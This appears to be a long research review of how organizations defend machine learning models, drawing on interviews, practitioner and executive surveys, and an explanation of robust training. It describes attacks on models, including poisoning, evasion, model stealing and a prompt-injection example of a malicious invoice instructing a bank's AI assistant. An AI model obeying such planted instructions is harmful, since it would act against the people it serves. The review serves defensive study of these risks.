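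Testing usually came late. Eleven participants said it started after developers had built the software, and four mentioned cases where it started just before release. A serious flaw found at that point can delay the product and force expensive changes. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of testing, the boss hinted that the blue team should win, to avoid trouble later. On a government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. At another organization, the red team consisted of four part-time interns.

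Another contractor's team got into a weather prediction system and paused the sensors linked to it. The team also made the system generate false disaster warnings, which managers at first thought might work as social media promotion. The managers later angrily ordered the team to stop. The contractor said that the defenders could not fix the flaw, which was in the system's architecture.

Ren and colleagues heard mainly from testers, and a manager might have described the same events differently. A company can have good reasons to release a product with a known flaw, for instance if few people could exploit it. But managers who signal in advance which side should win do so without weighing individual findings.

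Government requirements led to some work, but within narrow limits. One expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online content, and tried to make a chatbot reproduce them. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant firm in its industry on safety rules, because regulators were unlikely to single it out and stricter safety would make the product worse for customers.

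### Whether a budget, an owner or a mandate comes first

A budget would probably achieve little by itself, because without somebody responsible for spending it, money for security is likely to go to familiar problems such as phishing. All 28 organizations in the 2020 study called the subject important, but at least 12 large ones were not ready to assign anyone to it. No participant in the study by Mink and colleagues monitored a deployed model for attacks, and lack of money does not explain this, since a simple query limit is cheap.

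Naming an owner helps more, but how much depends on the defense. P20 could remove private information alone because the task was part of P20's job and did not burden anyone else. A data scientist could probably run an attack toolkit on a model in the same way. But an owner needs the consent of people with other goals to use a defense that lowers the accuracy of a bank's model or makes a data team record the origin of every loan. The red teams in China were clearly responsible for testing and still could not get flaws fixed. Mink and colleagues also cite earlier research on software security in which developers left everything to the designated expert, so naming an owner may lead everyone else to do less.

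P07's team is a partial exception. It worked on the problem even when clients did not ask, but somebody had already decided to pay for its specialists.

Defenses that reduce accuracy or involve several teams seem to need a mandate first, because only someone above those teams can settle conflicts between them. P15 earned privacy certifications to satisfy big clients, which suggests that practitioners find time for security when a client insists. *SecMLOps* (2026), which proposes a way to divide security work on machine learning systems, likewise starts with a business stakeholder who sets the security policy, and gives data scientists and engineers their own parts in carrying it out.

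Microsoft's history with ordinary software is a strong example. After a computer worm exploited a one-line error in its web server in 2001, the company stopped developing new software for two months in early 2002 to fix known security bugs. It paired security experts with developers, and the Security Development Lifecycle grew out of that work. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Windows Vista had 45% fewer reported vulnerabilities than Windows XP, although comparing two different products is imperfect. The decision followed an attack that nobody at the company could overlook, and it supplied a mandate, time and expertise together, so the effect of a mandate alone cannot be determined from it.

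A mandate can also be too vague or too narrow to help. The European developers whom Klymenko and colleagues interviewed felt unprepared for future privacy risks, partly because they found the regulations unclear. The keyword lists in China specified exactly what testers should look for, and some teams checked only for what was on them.

None of these studies compared similar companies with and without a mandate, so the order of the obstacles remains an inference from what people said. A simpler explanation may be that managers considered attacks on their models, judged them unlikely and sensibly assigned nobody to the work. To a data scientist, that decision would look much like neglect. Mink and colleagues interviewed mostly data scientists and engineers, who could report that the work had no budget and nobody responsible for it, but often had no way of knowing whether anyone above them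 had made a decision.

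## Surveys of practitioners on concern, relevance and defenses in place

A few dozen interviews can reveal why some practitioners leave defenses out, but not how many do so or whether experiencing an attack changes an organization's habits. Three surveys put such questions to more people or in a more standardized form. Grosse and colleagues received 139 responses, and Kakkad and colleagues received 12. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) draws on 83. None of the surveys used a random sample, so their percentages describe the respondents rather than the industry.

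### Who answered the largest survey

Grosse and colleagues used an anonymous questionnaire with 32 questions. They did not pay participants, so that nobody would take part for the money. They recruited first from their own contacts and then by sending direct messages to members of practitioner groups on Slack. One of these groups had formed around the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so its members were probably already interested in attacks. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they knew too little, had not come across the topic or thought it irrelevant to their area. The sample therefore probably overstates how much practitioners know and worry about attacks.

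About 29% of respondents had taken a course on adversarial machine learning, compared with three of the 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed. Machine learning engineers, machine learning researchers and data scientists made up nearly two thirds of the sample. The rest included auditors, product owners and specialists in fields such as medicine. As many as 35 respondents were academics without industry experience. Healthcare and IT security were the most common industries, and about a third of respondents worked for organizations with more than 500 employees.

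### What respondents had seen and what they expected

Grosse and colleagues asked respondents whether they had ever experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems. Twenty-four people (17.3%) said yes, and eight of them reported more than four circumventions. The researchers then asked these 24 people to describe the most severe case. Nine replies were blank or too vague to classify, six concerned data breaches, and four described ordinary security incidents, such as intruders using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Only five people, 3.6% of all respondents, described an attack on a model. Using 17.3% as the rate of such attacks may therefore overstate it almost fivefold.

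Some of the five cases are doubtful too. Three involved evasion. One respondent described job seekers who spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances, but the other two described image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Of the two poisoning cases, one was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees stalled or sabotaged the labeling of training data, fearing that automation would replace them. They needed no technical skill to harm the model and already had access to the data.

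Respondents described a few more cases later, when explaining why they considered an attack relevant. One respondent had watched users try different comments to learn what triggered the spam and abuse filters, then share what they found. This is evasion by repeated queries, although the respondent mentioned it when asked about membership inference. Five is therefore probably an undercount even of the attacks that respondents had noticed.

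Only 17.2% of respondents rated the risk of an attack within the next 12 months as high or very high, and about half rated it as low or very low. The question covered any attack related to the organization's AI systems, so some of those who rated the risk as high may have been thinking of an ordinary break-in.

The researchers first asked respondents about the most pressing security challenges, before mentioning any particular attack. They counted 21 mentions of adversarial machine learning in the answers, 35 of other security problems and 52 of data problems such as leaks and the handling of sensitive records. Poisoning was mentioned seven times, evasion three times and model stealing once. One respondent said that traditional attacks also work against AI systems and "still seem to be most prevalent".

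Respondents rated poisoning as the most relevant of the individual attacks. But poisoning always came first in the questionnaire, and Grosse and colleagues suspected that people rated later attacks lower because they were getting tired. As a check, they had included an impossible attack, in which altered training data would delete a model before it was trained. Respondents rated it far below the real attacks, which suggests that most read the descriptions with some care.

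Staff at IT security companies considered backdoors, evasion and membership inference more relevant than other respondents did. Healthcare staff showed no greater concern about membership inference than other respondents, although the attack can expose a patient's diagnosis. But with only 18 healthcare respondents, the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

### Which organizations had more measures in place

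Grosse and colleagues counted between zero and seven security measures for each respondent's organization. They tested whether four factors were associated with the count, adjusting each estimate for the other three. The number of measures rose with past circumventions (p = 0.012), the expected risk of an attack (p = 0.013) and the maturity of the organization's AI projects (p = 0.004). The maturity scale ran from evaluating possible uses to having had models in production for more than five years. The number of employees made no detectable difference (p = 0.87).

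These results do not show whether attacks lead organizations to adopt robust training or any other adversarial defense in particular, though they appear to support the view that organizations defend their models when they have reason to. The list consisted mostly of general measures such as documentation and incident response. Robust training would earn a company one point, under "mitigations", the same as writing down how its model works.

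The measure of past exposure is just as broad. A company that had lost computing power to cryptocurrency miners counted as exposed, and might sensibly have responded with an incident response plan, which would not make its model harder to fool. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because security testing and incident response make organizations more likely to notice a circumvention. Those with more measures may therefore have more incidents to report.

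Large organizations did not have more measures in place than smaller ones, which is some evidence that money is not the main obstacle. This evidence is limited, because a company's size is a poor guide to its AI team's budget, and several of the listed measures, such as guidelines, cost little anyway.

### Why respondents called an attack irrelevant

For each attack, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to explain their rating in their own words. More people explained why poisoning was relevant (69) than why it was not (51), and for the other attacks the two groups were about equal in size. The table shows how often respondents used each argument for irrelevance. Some respondents gave more than one argument. A dash means the researchers did not report the argument for that attack.

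| Reason for irrelevance | Poisoning | Evasion | Membership inference | Model stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker cannot reach the data or query the model | 14 | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| The attack does not fit the use case | 9 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Nobody would bother, or gain from it | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| People check the data or the model's work | 5 | – | – | – |
| Another defense is in place | 5 | 4 | – | – |
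| The data are not sensitive | – | – | 9 | – |
| The attack is hard to carry out | 3 | 3 | – | 4 |
| The model is soon out of date | – | – | – | 3 |

Many of these reasons are sound if the respondents described their systems correctly. One organization trained its model on clinical studies that it ran itself, so an outsider would have struggled to add false records. Another had no interface that let competitors query its models. Membership inference does little harm when the training data are public, and a stolen copy is worth little if the owner replaces the model every few weeks. These respondents had done a small version of the threat modeling that Evtimov and colleagues recommend.

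Respondents' other reasons address only part of the risk. The one who wrote that "no one can access the training samples" was presumably thinking of outsiders, but the saboteurs in the labeling case had access to them. Checking training data by hand stops clumsy tampering, but a reviewer could easily miss the 200 invented loans from the earlier example.

A few replies were plainly mistaken. In five cases, respondents dismissed evasion by talking about training data, which evasion does not change. One of them wrote that training data "is usually high quality". Another respondent relied on access controls, logging and encryption to stop evasion, apparently assuming, like several people in the interview studies, that an attacker has to break in. A respondent who worked with news saw little risk of membership inference because the models had learned from old data and now processed new data, but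 the attack targets the old data. A better argument would have been that published news is not secret.

One respondent thought model stealing was unlikely because nobody outside the organization would have the expertise to interpret the model's output. A competitor in the same business would probably have that expertise.

The wording of the questionnaire may have caused some of the confusion over evasion. To avoid jargon, Grosse and colleagues described each attack without naming it, and their description of evasion began with "altering test data". Many practitioners use "test data" for the records they hold back to measure accuracy, which outsiders can rarely access. The next sentence mentioned specially crafted inputs, but a hurried reader could well have answered that nobody had access. Some of the 11 people who gave that answer may have misread the question, and others may have had systems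 that were closed to outsiders.

One-line answers are too brief to tell whether the other judgments were right, especially the 21 times respondents doubted that an attacker would have a motive. Still, most of the arguments concerned the respondent's own system, and few people dismissed the whole subject as someone else's field. This favors the explanation that threats seem irrelevant, and it suggests that many decisions to go without a defense had some reasoning behind them. But that reasoning can become outdated. If the bank from the earlier examples used its credit model only in its own offices and then opened it to clients over the internet, "no query access" would no longer be true.

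### Which defenses practitioners had implemented

Boenisch and colleagues asked about 14 specific methods, which makes their survey better evidence on adversarial defenses than a count of general measures. They advertised an online questionnaire on social media and in machine learning groups on Reddit and LinkedIn between July and October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who clicked on the link, 94 completed the questionnaire. The researchers removed 11 students, leaving 83 respondents. Kakkad and colleagues give the number as 72 and describe the respondents as interviewees, but the original paper reports 83 questionnaire respondents. That total excludes a separate pilot study with 41 practitioners and 32 students.

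Fewer than 7% of the people who opened the survey finished it. Participants were unpaid, and the introduction told them it was about protecting machine learning systems, so those who finished probably cared about security more than most practitioners. Even so, 24% of them had heard of none of the four attacks listed: poisoning, evasion, inversion (querying a model to extract information about its training data) and impersonation (imitating a victim's data). The questionnaire briefly explained each attack, so unfamiliar names probably don't account for the result.

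The 14 methods fell into three groups:

- **Ordinary security and machine learning practice.** Up to half of respondents had implemented methods such as access control, cleaning the training data, recording its origin and watching what inputs a deployed model receives.
- **Methods aimed at attacks on models.** Few had used robust training, smoothed the model's output or slowed down its responses to queries, although a fair number knew of these methods. Boenisch and colleagues also put federated learning here, a technique that trains a shared model while the data stay on separate machines.
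- **Protection of privacy and ownership.** Most did not know methods such as differential privacy, computing on encrypted data or watermarking, which marks a model so that its owner can recognize a copy. Very few had used them.

Lost accuracy can explain only part of this pattern. A watermark normally has little effect on a model's predictions, yet few people had used one. Slowing down responses leaves predictions unchanged, though it makes honest clients wait. The methods in common use all have a purpose apart from stopping attacks, so practitioners seem to adopt what their ordinary work already calls for. Cleaning data improves the model, and monitoring its inputs shows when customers' behavior has changed.

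Between 10% and 20% of respondents, or roughly eight to 17 people, had implemented something against each of the four attacks. (Boenisch and colleagues write that these people had "implemented an attack", but the answer they ticked was about solutions to prevent one.) These rates are higher than the one in 21 participants in the study by Mink and colleagues. However, Boenisch and colleagues' question did not define what counts as a solution, and some respondents may have ticked the box for poisoning because they restrict access to their data.

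In a survey by Boenisch and colleagues, 65% of respondents called the security of their models important or very important, but these respondents knew no more about attacks and defenses than the rest. The simplest explanation is that few people would call security unimportant in a survey about security. When asked who looked after the security of models, some respondents in companies of every size said nobody did.

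A question about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives limited evidence of what a legal requirement achieves. Most of the 64 respondents who worked in the EU said that it had not changed their machine learning work. The changes that others reported mainly concerned secure storage, anonymization and documentation. One respondent had "checked some boxes in AWS", Amazon's cloud service, and another hoped that the cloud providers' default settings were secure enough. The GDPR does not prescribe robust training or query monitoring, so it is not surprising that practitioners responded with more familiar measures.

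### What twelve answers can and cannot establish

Kakkad and colleagues recruited participants through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a message board for their university's alumni. Twenty-four people responded, and the researchers chose the 12 who worked in machine learning or security and met their other requirements. Eight participants (reported as 68%) said security practices would most affect a model's accuracy, two (16%) said the time it takes, and two (16%) said its overall performance.

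Even if the 12 had been a random sample, eight out of 12 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 90%. The question also asked about the "impact" on accuracy without saying whether the impact was good or bad. Kakkad and colleagues interpret the answers as a worry about lost accuracy, which is plausible and agrees with what P11 told Mink and colleagues about banks. But respondents did not say whether they had ever turned down a defense for that reason.

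The link that Kakkad and colleagues report between a background in security and concern about attacks is not statistically significant when their test is calculated correctly. They used Fisher's exact test, which adds up the probabilities of the observed result and of every result that is equally or less likely, assuming no link exists. They calculated only the probability of the observed result. The full calculation gives a p-value of about 0.07 for education in security, where they report 0.035, and about 0.80 for work experience in security, where they report 0.017. Both recalculated values are above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

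The answers for education even show the opposite pattern. Three of the five people without any education in security called security "extremely relevant" to machine learning, but only one of the seven with such an education did, and the other six chose "moderately relevant". Kakkad and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to generalize from and that many participants had ties to one university. Their survey is useful for individual opinions, such as one participant's suggestion to hire attackers to try to break a system, but it can't show which obstacle matters most.

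### Larger surveys from 2025 and 2026

Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, still relied on the 2020 answers to describe how little practitioners know about attacks. Those answers predate the spread of products built on other companies' language models.

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build AI agents, recruiting them through events and professional networks between July and October 2025. They concentrated on 86 systems in production or pilot use, and also interviewed 20 teams. The survey covers engineering in general and does not focus on adversarial defenses. Reliability was the biggest challenge for these developers, who dealt with security mainly by restricting how their agents operate.

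Such restrictions were common. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. About half of the systems mainly serve the organization's own employees, and some interviewed teams had released their agents internally first because mistakes and security problems would do less damage there. Pan and colleagues found that these teams accepted limits largely to make their agents reliable, so it is unclear how many of the limits count as adversarial defenses. The independent developers in China accepted limits for the same reason.

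In the same survey, about 70% of the teams write instructions for an existing model and do not change its internal parameters. Robust training and differentially private training both change those parameters, so most of these developers could not use either without building their systems differently. Questions about robust training may therefore have little relevance to today's developers.

A 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, was larger still, with 536 IT and security practitioners and 57 senior security executives. Few of them are likely to build models. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*, 78% of organizations had experienced confirmed or suspected "AI-enabled" attacks in the past year. That term covers any attack in which the attacker uses AI, so the figure doesn't measure attacks on models. More relevant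 here, half of the executives said their organization had a formal AI risk program, compared with 36% of the practitioners, so the answer evidently depends on who is asked.

### Whether knowledge leads to adoption

Grosse and colleagues compared respondents who had taken a course on adversarial machine learning with those who had not, which offers a test of whether practitioners fail to adopt defenses because they regard security as another field. The 40 who had taken a course reported an average of 3.45 measures, and the other 99 reported 2.72. The researchers write that knowledge led to more measures and give a p-value of 0.0024, but their appendix gives 0.05 for the same test. The test statistic in the appendix also corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, so 0.0024 is probably an error.

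A p-value of 0.05 is weak support here. Grosse and colleagues ran dozens of tests on the same answers, and on average one test in 20 will reach that level when there is no real effect. The measures also come from the same broad list as before, so even a real difference of 0.7 measures might mean only that people who have taken a course work for organizations with better documentation.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. People may take a course because they already worry about attacks or because their manager has just assigned them the problem. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the link between knowledge and concern to the chicken and the egg. An employer that takes security seriously may both pay for courses and write incident response plans, in which case neither causes the other. Trained people may also just notice more of what their organization does. Respondents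 described their employers' measures from memory, and a data scientist who has never heard of security testing for models may not know that another team does it.

People who had taken a course considered every real attack on the list more relevant than people who had not. But they were not significantly more likely to expect an attack on their own organization within a year, and that expectation was one of the factors associated with having more defensive measures. A course may teach people to take attacks seriously in general without convincing them that their own systems are at risk.

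In a survey, Boenisch and colleagues found that awareness rose with years of experience in machine learning and was higher among people who develop their own models or tools. But they calculated awareness from answers that ranged from never having heard of a method to having implemented it, so someone who has implemented more defenses scores as more aware by definition. The survey therefore cannot show whether awareness leads practitioners to use defenses. Better evidence comes from Klymenko and colleagues' interviews with European developers, who knew most of the 18 privacy protections on the researchers' list but used few.

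Experiments on ordinary software come closer to separating knowledge from other causes. Boenisch and colleagues cite two studies by Naiakshina and colleagues, with 20 and 40 computer science students, on how programmers store passwords. Students who knew about security did not necessarily write secure code. Their use of security measures increased significantly only when the researchers explicitly asked for it, which supports the view that a mandate matters more than awareness.

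The comparison has limits, because storing passwords safely is a routine task with well-known solutions. A programmer told to do it can look up a solution in an afternoon, whereas differentially private training takes considerable study. For the harder defenses, practitioners probably need both the knowledge and an instruction to use it. To find out which is scarcer, researchers could give some teams a course and others an explicit requirement, then check months later which defenses each team had deployed.

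## Surveys of security leaders on ownership and budgets

An explicit requirement to defend models would normally come from executives, and since late 2025 several firms have asked them who is responsible for securing AI and who pays for it. Most respondents are chief information security officers (CISOs), other senior managers or security staff. They know their company's policies, job titles and budgets, but few of them train models, so they may not know whether a data scientist there has ever tried robust training.

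Most of the firms behind these polls sell security advice, products or recruitment. Their figures can be accurate, but a firm that sells security testing has a reason to ask about testing and to headline any gap it finds. Polls of CISOs also leave out organizations without one. Among organizations surveyed by the consulting firm Deloitte, 49% had a CISO in 2026, up from 31% in 2023.

### Who is accountable for AI

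In October 2026, IANS, which sells security research and advice, and Artico Search, which recruits executives, published a survey on how companies organize their security. Both firms could gain business if companies created more senior security posts. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports that, of the 514 CISOs who answered the survey's questions about AI, between 15% and 19%, depending on company size, said that no single executive is accountable for AI governance. At the other companies, the executive responsible varies with revenue.

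| Annual revenue | CISOs who answered | CISO is accountable | Chief information officer is accountable | Dedicated head of AI security | Head of AI security with another job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% | 6% | 38% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% | 9% | – |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% | 18% | 47% |

At companies in the top group, the most common answer was a chief AI officer or head of AI, at 22%. Adding the last two columns for that group gives the survey's most quoted figure, that 65% of "large" companies have a head of AI security. "Large" means at least $10 billion in revenue, whereas the large organizations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed in 2020 had more than 1,000 employees. The group had only 73 respondents, so even if the sample were random, the true share could be from about 54% to 75%. Only about 13 of the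 73 companies had made head of AI security a dedicated job.

Coker (2026), in *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*, compares the 65% with 9% at medium-sized companies and 6% at small ones, but those two lower figures appear to count only dedicated roles. Measured the same way as the 65%, the share at companies with under $1 billion in revenue is 44%, so the difference between large and small companies is much narrower than that comparison implies.

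An executive who is accountable for AI governance is not necessarily responsible for defending models. Governance typically covers which AI tools employees may use, what data they may enter and who approves a new system. A chief AI officer at the bank from the earlier examples could make all these decisions for the credit model without deciding who limits clients' queries or who checks purchased loan records for poisoning. A head of AI security is closer to that work, but one who also holds another role may have time for little besides policy.

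Pentera, which sells security testing, had a research firm survey 300 senior security executives in December 2025 for its *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026). All worked at US companies with at least 3,000 employees. When asked "Who owns the security of your AI ecosystem within your organization?", 56% said that several teams share the responsibility, 20% named the security team, 16% IT or infrastructure, and 6% an outside provider. Only 2% named the research or application team, where people who build models would most likely work, and 1% said nobody had been given the task.

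Sharing responsibility can work if each team knows its part. At a bank, for example, data engineers could check records while the security team monitors queries. But an executive might also answer "shared responsibility" if no one had divided up the work, and practitioners in the interview studies often assumed that another team was handling it.

*My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) summarizes a third survey, in which over 300 security professionals answered questions that Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu wrote. The CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organizations. One in eight respondents said that several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said that their organization had not decided who was accountable. Sharing was much rarer than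 in Pentera's poll, probably because this survey asked about accountability for decisions, and a CISO can make the decisions while several teams do the work.

### What executives fear and what they have installed

In mid-2026, the accounting and consulting firm PwC surveyed 3,934 executives from 71 countries for its *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026). Half of the security leaders named attacks on AI systems among the threats they were least prepared for, ahead of cloud threats (40%), third-party breaches (34%) and ransomware (33%). Respondents could choose several threats, and the 50% counts everyone who ranked attacks on AI systems among their top five gaps (Markovic, 2026, *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*).

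On a separate question about "AI-enabled attacks", 52% of security and risk leaders put adversarial attacks in their top five, and the same share chose data poisoning. *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) gives 52% as the headline result, apparently from this question.

A year earlier, PwC's *2026 Global Digital Trust Insights* put cloud threats first, at 33%. Leaders in that survey ranked a top three instead of a top five, which lowers every percentage, so the two years can't be compared directly to show that concern has surged. Feeling unprepared for an attack is also different from expecting one, and a security chief could reasonably rank attacks on AI first for lack of preparation and still spend the money on ransomware. PwC also has an interest in the answer, since it recommends that companies hire outside partners for skills they lack.

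IANS asked what companies had actually installed. For IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), it surveyed 113 CISOs with Artico Search in April and May 2026. Two thirds (66%) had a separate AI policy, and 61% were aligning with NIST's framework for managing AI risk. Technical measures were much less common:

- 31% logged and monitored prompts.
- 19% had defenses against prompt injection.
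- 16% used red teaming or adversarial testing designed for AI.
- 15% filtered outputs or used guardrails on responses.

About 71% had never tested their AI systems by attacking them, and 37% said such testing was not currently a priority.

These figures help test the explanation that threats seem irrelevant. If organizations defended their systems according to exposure, those whose AI reads outside data should usually have defenses against prompt injection. IANS found that 74% of AI environments draw data from external sources. Even if every organization with such a defense were in that group, about three quarters of the group would have none. Some of these undefended organizations may be right not to worry, because a data feed from a trusted supplier is harder to tamper with than a public web page, but this is unlikely to account for all of them.

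Pentera reported a much higher figure for testing, with 52% of companies including AI systems in penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in. Its respondents all worked at big companies, and attacking the server around a model may count as testing AI even if the tester never tries to fool the model. Some answers also contradict each other. Respondents could tick more than one answer about their controls, and 75% said they use existing security tools to protect AI while 33% said they have no technical controls for it, so at least 8% must have ticked both.

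### Neglect or sensible use of existing tools

Zeltser was surprised to find that organizations most often secure AI with general-purpose security tools and processes, followed by features that AI and cloud providers build into their services, then controls that organizations build themselves, and lastly products made specifically for AI security. Similarly, only 11% of Pentera's respondents had dedicated AI security tools.

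Respondents to Zeltser and Yu's survey were self-selected. The SANS Institute (2026), where Zeltser is a faculty fellow, announced the survey in July, and readers of its website were openly invited to spend about five minutes on it. Zeltser and Yu also maintain a catalog of AI security products, but their main finding does little to promote those products.

Organizations may be neglecting attacks on the models themselves, which general security tools often miss. Zeltser reports that the parts that make AI agents work, such as prompts and retrieved documents, were the least likely to have their own controls. Yet respondents most often named those documents and prompts, along with agents' login credentials, as what worried them most, which suggests they did not think the risk was negligible.

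In March 2026, the consulting firm BCG surveyed 302 CISOs together with GLG, a company that sells access to experts. Fewer than 20% had adopted prompt injection detection. CISOs whose companies had more AI-specific controls were far less likely to report significant harm from exploited AI vulnerabilities or from data leaked to AI tools. Companies that monitor more should notice more incidents, so better detection cannot explain this result. Good management might explain it, because a well-run company probably has both more controls and fewer incidents.

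Organizations may instead be making sensible use of tools that already work. Ordinary access control can stop a bank's AI assistant from moving money, even if a malicious invoice contains instructions to do so, and many companies already run software that limits how often a client can query a service. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, companies' top AI security concern is data exposure, ahead of prompt injection and poisoning. Existing data protection tools address at least part of that concern.

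Buyers also have reason to wait, because a product bought early may soon need replacing. More than one in ten of the products cataloged in Zeltser's *AI Security Market Field Guide* had already been acquired, although the market is only a few years old. Jake Williams, an adviser at IANS, argues in the firm's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* that the right tool 18 months from now probably won't resemble anything on sale today.

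The ranking does not settle the question because it does not show whether anyone has compared the existing tools with the attacks. It also provides little evidence about robust training or differentially private training, which a data science team would normally do itself rather than buy. The second reading seems strongest for companies that have restricted what their AI can access and weakest for those that let an agent read outside documents and act on sensitive accounts, since a general tool may detect only normal activity by an authorized program.

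### Budgets and staff

In Pentera's poll, only 1% of companies had a separate budget for AI security, while 78% paid for it from wider security budgets and 21% had no budget for AI security but expected to add one within a year. A company in the 78% might spend heavily on protecting its models or spend almost nothing.

Pentera asked executives for the two biggest barriers to securing AI. Half chose a lack of expertise, 48% chose not knowing where their company uses AI, and 17% chose a limited budget. Money also played a small role in the earlier surveys, but executives help set budgets and may be reluctant to say they are too small. Expertise also costs money. A data scientist whose manager allows no time to learn about defenses might reasonably call that a budget problem.

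Budgets for "AI" often have little to do with defending models. In PwC's survey, 84% of security and finance leaders expected cybersecurity budgets to grow, and 58% of security leaders ranked AI among their top priorities. Muncaster reports that the leading AI items were responsible governance (42%), platform hardening (38%) and supply chain security (35%), while many companies also wanted AI to detect threats and fraud. The consulting firm EY found that 9% of senior security leaders spend at least a quarter of their budget on AI tools for cybersecurity, and that 48% expect to within two years. A bank could buy these tools without making its credit model any harder to fool.

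Lagonsin (2026), in *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*, reports that 81% of the CISOs in the IANS survey who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years controlled the AI security budget, compared with 50% of the pessimists. The optimists were also more likely to have fully staffed security teams (41% against 9%). However, the survey measured confidence, and confident CISOs may know less about what could go wrong.

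Government statistics are more representative but less detailed. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Of the businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices for managing its risks, 38% planned them within a year and 31% had no plans. Some of these businesses had not yet adopted AI and so had little to secure. But even if every business with such practices was already using AI, only about 35% of AI users would have them.

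DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* contrasts the survey's random sample, which included very small businesses, with surveys that cover only larger organizations or collect answers only online. In the smallest businesses, the person most responsible for security was usually an owner or manager, and only 3% of these respondents had an IT role. These businesses have no data science team to instruct, and "security practices" there might mean a rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot.

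Official staffing figures cover security in general. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) estimates that about 143,000 people worked in cybersecurity in 2024 and that the country was short of around 3,800 workers, under 3% of the workforce. If half of the executives in Pentera's US poll lack expertise in securing AI, the main shortage may be of staff who understand models rather than of security staff in general.

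### Whether a mandate has reached data science teams

Executives pay more attention to AI security than they did in 2020, when only six of the 28 organizations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed were ready to assign staff to it. The samples are too different for a precise comparison, but a post such as head of AI security would have been hard to find then. Most companies in the IANS survey now have an AI policy.

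Far fewer have the defenses, which may suggest that a mandate has reached executives but not the people who work under them. The gap between executives and practitioners in the SANS survey is consistent with this, but the survey included only 57 executives, so the gap is barely larger than chance could produce. It is also little evidence about data scientists.

The IANS figures suggest that much of the delay occurs before security leaders give data scientists any instructions. More than a third of CISOs said that adversarial testing was not a priority, so they may have no instructions to give. Guardrails and prompt injection detection are also rare, even though security teams can often install them without a data scientist's help, so the handoff between security and data science is probably not the only obstacle. Many executives seem to have a mandate to write AI policies, which is a much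 smaller task than defending models.

Assigning responsibility for AI security may help organizations adopt controls. In the survey by Zeltser and Yu, respondents whose organizations had not decided who was accountable were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. However, the undecided group included only about 40 people, and the difference may arise because organizations that take AI security seriously both name an owner and install controls.

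For a company that rents a language model, it may matter little whether the mandate extends to data scientists, because security and deployment staff can limit what the model may access. It matters more for a bank that trains its own credit model, because only its data scientists can implement certain defenses. None of these polls asked data scientists whether they had been told to implement such defenses.

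## Experiments on what defenses cost and how well they hold

Few of the practitioners who expected defenses to reduce accuracy and take extra time had tried one. Researchers have measured these effects, mostly on public benchmarks. Some restrictions on AI agents barely affect accuracy or running time, while robust training can take more than ten times the usual computing.

### How robust training works and why it takes longer

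Ordinary training looks for the model parameters that give the lowest average error on the training data. Robust training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average error after an attacker has altered every input as harmfully as possible within set limits:

min over *θ* of E [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*( *f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y* ) ]

- *x* is a training input, such as a photo, and *y* is its correct label.
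- *δ* is a change to the input, and *S* is the set of changes that the data scientist assumes an attacker can make.
- *f* is the model, and *θ* stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- *L* is the loss, which is large when the model's answer is far from *y*.
- "max" picks the most damaging change to each input, E averages the resulting losses over the training data, and "min" picks the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

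For photos, the set *S* usually allows each color value to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people barely notice. The model learns to resist only the changes in *S*, so a data scientist who guesses wrong about which changes an attacker will make gets little protection.

Nobody can calculate the worst change exactly for a large network, so data scientists approximate it with a search in small steps. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use ten. One training step goes like this:

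1. The computer takes a batch of photos with their labels.
2. It runs the model on each photo and calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a slight change in each color value.
3. It moves every color value by two steps in the direction that raises the loss. If a value ends up more than eight steps from the original, the computer moves it back to eight.
4. It repeats the second and third operations until it has done them ten times.
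5. It runs the model on the altered photos and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, still using the original labels as the correct answers.

Most of the computing goes into forward passes through the network, which produce an answer, and backward passes, which produce a gradient. Ordinary training needs one pair of passes per batch. Robust training with a *K*-step search needs *K* pairs to alter the photos and one more to adjust the parameters, so it takes roughly *K* + 1 times as much computing. With *K* = 10, a model that normally trains in one day takes about 11 days. The multiple is approximate because some pairs take less computing than others and some versions also run the model on the unaltered photos.

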